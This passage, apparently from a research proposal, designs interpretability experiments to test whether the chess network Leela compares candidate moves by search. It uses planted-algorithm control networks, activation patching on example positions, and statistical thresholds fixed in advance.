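Nobody has run the experiment proposed below. It combines published methods that researchers have mostly used for other questions. It starts with networks whose algorithm is already known, because we can't trust the test's results on Leela until we've checked that it detects search deliberately built into a network.

### Planting the explanations in small networks

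*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know exactly what the network computes. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their weights. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones because most of the compiled weights and activations are zero, so a test that works on compiled networks may fail on Leela.

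Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) got around this in *InterpBench* by training ordinary-looking networks to follow a chosen program. They assign each intermediate value in the program, such as "what move B wins", to a part of the network. During training they run the network on two inputs, copy that part's activations from one run into the other, and penalise the network unless its answer changes as the program's would. They also penalise it if copying activations from any unassigned part changes the answer. Without this second penalty, unassigned parts still affected the output.

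For the proposed experiment, the controls would be small transformers, built like Leela, that play a reduced form of chess with few pieces. They need five programs, because search can take two forms:

1. The pattern program scores each first move from a fixed list of features of the present board.
2. The single-line program works out the most promising move and plays it if it wins material. Otherwise it plays something safe.
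3. The parallel program works out several moves and scores each from its own result.
4. The weighing program does the same, but lowers a move's score when a rival's result is good.
5. The redirecting program works out several moves briefly, and looks further along the second-best line if the best one fails.

All five should choose the same move in nearly every ordinary position. The testers should have to sort the networks by the test results, without knowing which is which. Twelve networks per program would make 60. A test with a true error rate of 5% would sort all 60 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.95^60 = 0.046), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics card to train a network, but their networks were much simpler than these, and nobody has yet planted an algorithm that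 plays even reduced chess.

The Sokoban network can serve as a control in which the link between routes was learned in training, not planted. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights through which two routes suppress each other, so the test should detect this link in the intact network and stop detecting it after those weights are set to zero.

### How well current methods recover a known algorithm

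Gupta and colleagues tried five methods for finding the relevant parts of a network on 16 of their planted networks. ACDC, which removes connections and keeps those that matter, worked best. A method based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes) did about as well, but a cruder version did poorly. They also found that setting parts outside the planted algorithm to zero changed the output, while replacing them with their average did not. The proposed experiment therefore copies activations from other real boards instead of setting them to zero.

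More recent results are less encouraging. Researchers usually judge a proposed set of parts by its *faithfulness*, meaning how little the network's output changes when they replace everything else. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large sets that four discovery methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful set reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. The error rate also depended on the kind of replacement. On a task about comparing years, for which they built the sets themselves, it was 4.4% with activations from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros.

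Geng and colleagues blame the replacement itself, because it gives the remaining parts inputs they don't normally receive. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent errors, 96 of the rankings reversed.

In another standard test, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The best three of six methods in *CircuitKIT* (2026) got perfect patching scores on this test, but found only 60% to 67% of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no combination of method and measure found all of those heads. The hand-made list may be wrong, so planted algorithms are a better standard for comparison.

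Current methods are not reliable enough to recover Leela's whole algorithm. The proposed experiment needs only a few measurements that come out differently for the five programs, and the controls show whether they do.

### A position with four lines

Each position needs two good first moves (A and B), a move with an irrelevant continuation (C), and a decoy that looks attractive but loses (D). Here is a small example, with White to move.

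```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . N p r
4  . . r . P . . p
3  . . . . . P . P
2  P . . . . . P .
1  R . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

- In A, the knight goes to g7, where it attacks the king and the rook on h5. The king has to move, and the knight takes the rook.
- In B, the knight goes to d6 and attacks the king and the other rook, which it then takes on c4.
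- In D, the knight takes the pawn on h4, and the pawn on g5 takes the knight.
- In C, White plays the pawn from a2 to a3, with the rook to follow on b1.

Cruz found that few Lichess puzzles qualify, so ordinary games are a better source of positions. Lichess has published more than 7 billion games, and a chess program could pick out positions where two first moves are about equally good. Dropping Cruz's requirement that a single altered board spoil both lines would also help, because the experiment disturbs one line at a time and each line can have its own altered board.

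In most of the positions, different pieces should make moves A and B, because Lin and colleagues found that Leela's top two moves share more features when they start from the same square (an overlap of 13.7%, against 7.05% in general). The example uses one knight for both moves to keep the board simple.

### Disturbing the rival line

In the first intervention, the experimenter damages B's continuation and measures A's score relative to unrelated moves, which removes the automatic gain from normalisation. In the example, the altered board has an extra black pawn on b5 that guards c4, so White would lose the knight after taking the rook. The experimenter copies only the activations at c4 from that board into the original run.

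Lin and colleagues have shown why a move's raw score is worth measuring separately from its probability. In one position, they switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2. The probability of a mating queen move rose from 28.8% to 90.6%, while the raw scores of its two main rivals fell sharply. The rivals' fall alone would have raised the probability to about 72%. The rest of the increase came from the queen move's own raw score, which rose from 2.04 to 3.53. The result shows that the measurement is practical, but it doesn't show whether the network compares lines, because the feature doesn't belong to a rival line.

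Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment close to this intervention. In positions where Leela clearly preferred one move, switching off a feature behind a move changed later features behind the same move by 67.1% on average, but changed those behind the other leading move by only 1.8%. They take this as evidence that Leela works on its moves in parallel, and it does favour parallel scoring. But an average over thousands of pairs could hide a comparison that involves only a handful of features, and a network that clearly prefers one move has little left to compare.

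### Inserting a refutation

The second intervention makes A fail at a late step. Lin and colleagues did something similar in the same position, where the queen mates on h7. They copied a feature meaning "covered by the opponent's rook" onto h7, which the rook did not cover, and the probability of the queen move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. In the example here, the experimenter would mark h5 as guarded, so that White's knight would be lost after taking the rook there.

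A's score should then fall if the network has worked out the line, but a learned pattern could produce the same fall. The experimenter should therefore leave out of the training data every position where this kind of guard spoils this kind of fork, much as in p.b.'s thought experiment, so that only a network that works out lines would take the guard into account. This is possible for the controls and for new networks trained from scratch, but not for Leela.

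The experimenter then checks whether the network works out B further once A has failed. Suppose B's fifth move is the knight's retreat from c4 to e3. Disturbing e3 might lower B's score by 0.2 when A is intact and by 0.7 when A has been refuted. The larger drop would mean that A's failure had made the later part of B matter more. If the network scored A and B in parallel, the drop would be 0.2 in both cases.

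Leela has few layers left for this once the outcome of a line reaches the first move's square, so a fairer test would use a recurrent network given extra steps.

### Swapping the evaluations

The third intervention swaps what the network has computed about the value of A and B. To do this, the experimenter can take many positions in which a capture wins a rook outright and many in which the opponent recaptures, and average the difference between their activations. Moving an activation along this average difference should change the apparent value of the capture and little else, whereas swapping the full activations at h5 and c4 would also swap information about which pieces stand there.

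It is best to make the swap in two steps, first giving A the value of B and then giving B the old value of A. In the example, a rook might count as 5, and the damage might reduce B's apparent value to 3.5. A parallel network might subtract a fixed 2 from each value to get the score. A network that weighs the moves might instead subtract 0.4 times the rival's value, which is also 2 at the start.

| Step | Value of A | Value of B | Scores of A and B, parallel | Scores of A and B, weighing |
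|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 5 | 5 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 3.0 and 3.0 |
| B's continuation disturbed | 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 and 1.5 | 3.6 and 1.5 |
| A given B's value | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.1 and 2.1 |
| B given A's old value | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 and 3.0 | 1.5 and 3.6 |

Both networks end up preferring B, so the final choice doesn't tell them apart. The third row does, because when A loses value, B's score rises from 1.5 to 2.1 in the weighing network, even though the experiment doesn't change B directly.

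### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Multi-move pattern | Single-line look-ahead | Parallel scoring | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb A's continuation, then B's, in the same position | Either may lower its own move's score | Only one of them lowers its own move's score | Each lowers its own move's score | Each lowers its own move's score |
| Disturb B's continuation, read A's score | No change | No change, or a rise if A is the fallback | No change | Rises if the network weighs the moves |
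| Insert an untrained kind of refutation into A, read A's score | No change | Falls if A is the line it follows | Falls | Falls |
| Then disturb B's fifth move, read B's score | No added effect | No added effect | No added effect | A larger effect if the network redirects its effort |
| Swap the evaluations | No consistent effect | The choice changes only through the line it follows | The choice follows, and each half moves one score | The choice follows, and each half moves both scores if the network weighs them |

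The first row is a causal candidate count for two moves. It is needed because the second row can't distinguish search from a single-line network that falls back on A when B fails. Such a network never computes A's continuation, so disturbing that continuation would have no effect.

The decoy and the irrelevant line are checks for false positives. A disturbance of the same size on C's squares should not affect the scores of A and B. Removing D's refutation should raise D's score if the network has computed that refutation. If the removal also lowers the scores of A and B relative to unrelated moves, the network includes rejected moves in its comparison too.

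### States the network never meets

Copying activations at c4 from another board produces a combination that no real board would. The activations at c4 then represent a guarded rook, while those at b5 represent no pawn to guard it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of one state at the edge with the vertical position of another can give a state √2 × r from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, and that pathway may happen to give the expected answer.

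In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models and then made 1.4 million interventions. They found that checking whether the altered activations look normal is a poor safeguard. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at picking out the successes that came through a planted pathway. A better check was to hold the later neurons within their normal range and see whether the effect survived. This was good at finding pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, but much less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

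Their tests on unmodified models are more reassuring, since at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. Interventions that an optimiser has tuned to produce a particular answer are riskier. On the he-or-she task, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes went mainly through the planted pathways, at least for the kinds of pathway that the range check can detect. This is why the swap above uses an average difference instead of a direction trained to change the move.

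The experiment should repeat every intervention with the later neurons held in range. Wherever possible, it should also make the corresponding change to the board itself. If copying activations from the board with a pawn on b5 raises A's score, putting a pawn on b5 should raise it too.

### Repair and spread-out information

Networks can compensate for the removal of a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often had a larger effect than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for about 0.3.

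Repair within B would make B's continuation look unimportant, but repair can also look like search. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that earlier work traced part of repair to layer normalisation, which rescales each list of activations to a standard size. If A and B both store information at f5, removing B's part could enlarge A's part through this rescaling alone. This is a second reason to use positions in which different pieces make the two moves.

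The same paper argues that much apparent repair is not a response to damage. Some components always push against others, so removing a component also removes the push against it. Disturbing B by a quarter, a half and the full amount would help distinguish a standing connection from a backup, because a standing connection should show up even at small doses, while a backup might appear only once the damage is large. The Sokoban network chooses between routes through a standing push of this kind, so one between A and B would not be an error to correct for.

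Information may also be spread over several places. Lin and colleagues found three features that carry information about a bishop's control of h7 to that square. Cutting the connections from the bishop's square in all three lowered the probability of the mating queen move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Pushing the same features further in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%, but this puts the network in a less natural state. The experiment should therefore disturb all the squares on B's continuation together and cut L12H17 as well as L12H12, since Cruz suggests that the two heads may complement each other. Larger disturbances are more likely to affect A by accident, so the disturbance of C's squares used for comparison must be enlarged to match.

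### Numbers of positions and thresholds fixed in advance

Parallel scoring predicts no change in A's score, so the experiment needs enough positions to make a null result informative. Cruz's largest group contained 111 puzzles. If the change varies between positions with a standard deviation of 1 (a guess that a pilot study should replace), 111 positions give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.19. That is narrow enough to detect the rise of 0.6 in the example but too wide to rule out a weak link. About 800 positions would narrow the interval to ±0.07 and give an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 0.1.

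Each position also needs several altered boards, just as Geng and colleagues used three sources of replacement activations for every prompt. These repeats let the experimenter measure the effect of each continuation separately in every position.

With many layers and squares to choose from, an experimenter can easily find an effect by chance. If the experimenter tests 15 layers at the 5% level and reports the best, the chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent, is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. The experimenter should choose the layers, squares and thresholds using the controls and a small set of practice positions, publish those choices, and only then test the remaining positions, once.

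### Results that would remain ambiguous

The test would miss some comparisons. If a network finds its best result and subtracts it from every move's score, the differences between scores stay the same, so the probabilities match those from parallel scoring. The test could also miss a comparison that takes place somewhere the experimenter did not disturb. The controls reduce this risk only if Leela compares moves in roughly the same way as the planted networks.

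If refuting A makes B's later moves matter more, but A and B never affect each other's scores, the network may be trying lines one at a time until one works, without ever comparing the results of two lines.

A failed swap is also hard to interpret. The experimenter may have found the wrong direction, or the network may not store evaluations for separate moves. It may also store them, but later layers may override them, as in the puzzles where Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's late preference for safe moves overrode a solution. Reading the scores at layer 12 or 13 as well as at the output would help detect this third case. If the scores follow the swap at the earlier layer but not at the output, the late layers are responsible.

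The line between a broad pattern and parallel scoring would stay unclear in Leela itself, because nobody can remove a tactic from training that has already happened. Even a clean result would not prove that only one description fits, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different algorithms can pass the same causal tests on one network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a method for estimating whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. As an extra check, this method could be used to compare a network trained normally on the reduced chess with each of the five kinds of control. If the normally trained network matched the weighing networks in that comparison and also behaved like them under the three interventions, a parallel-scoring account would be hard to defend.
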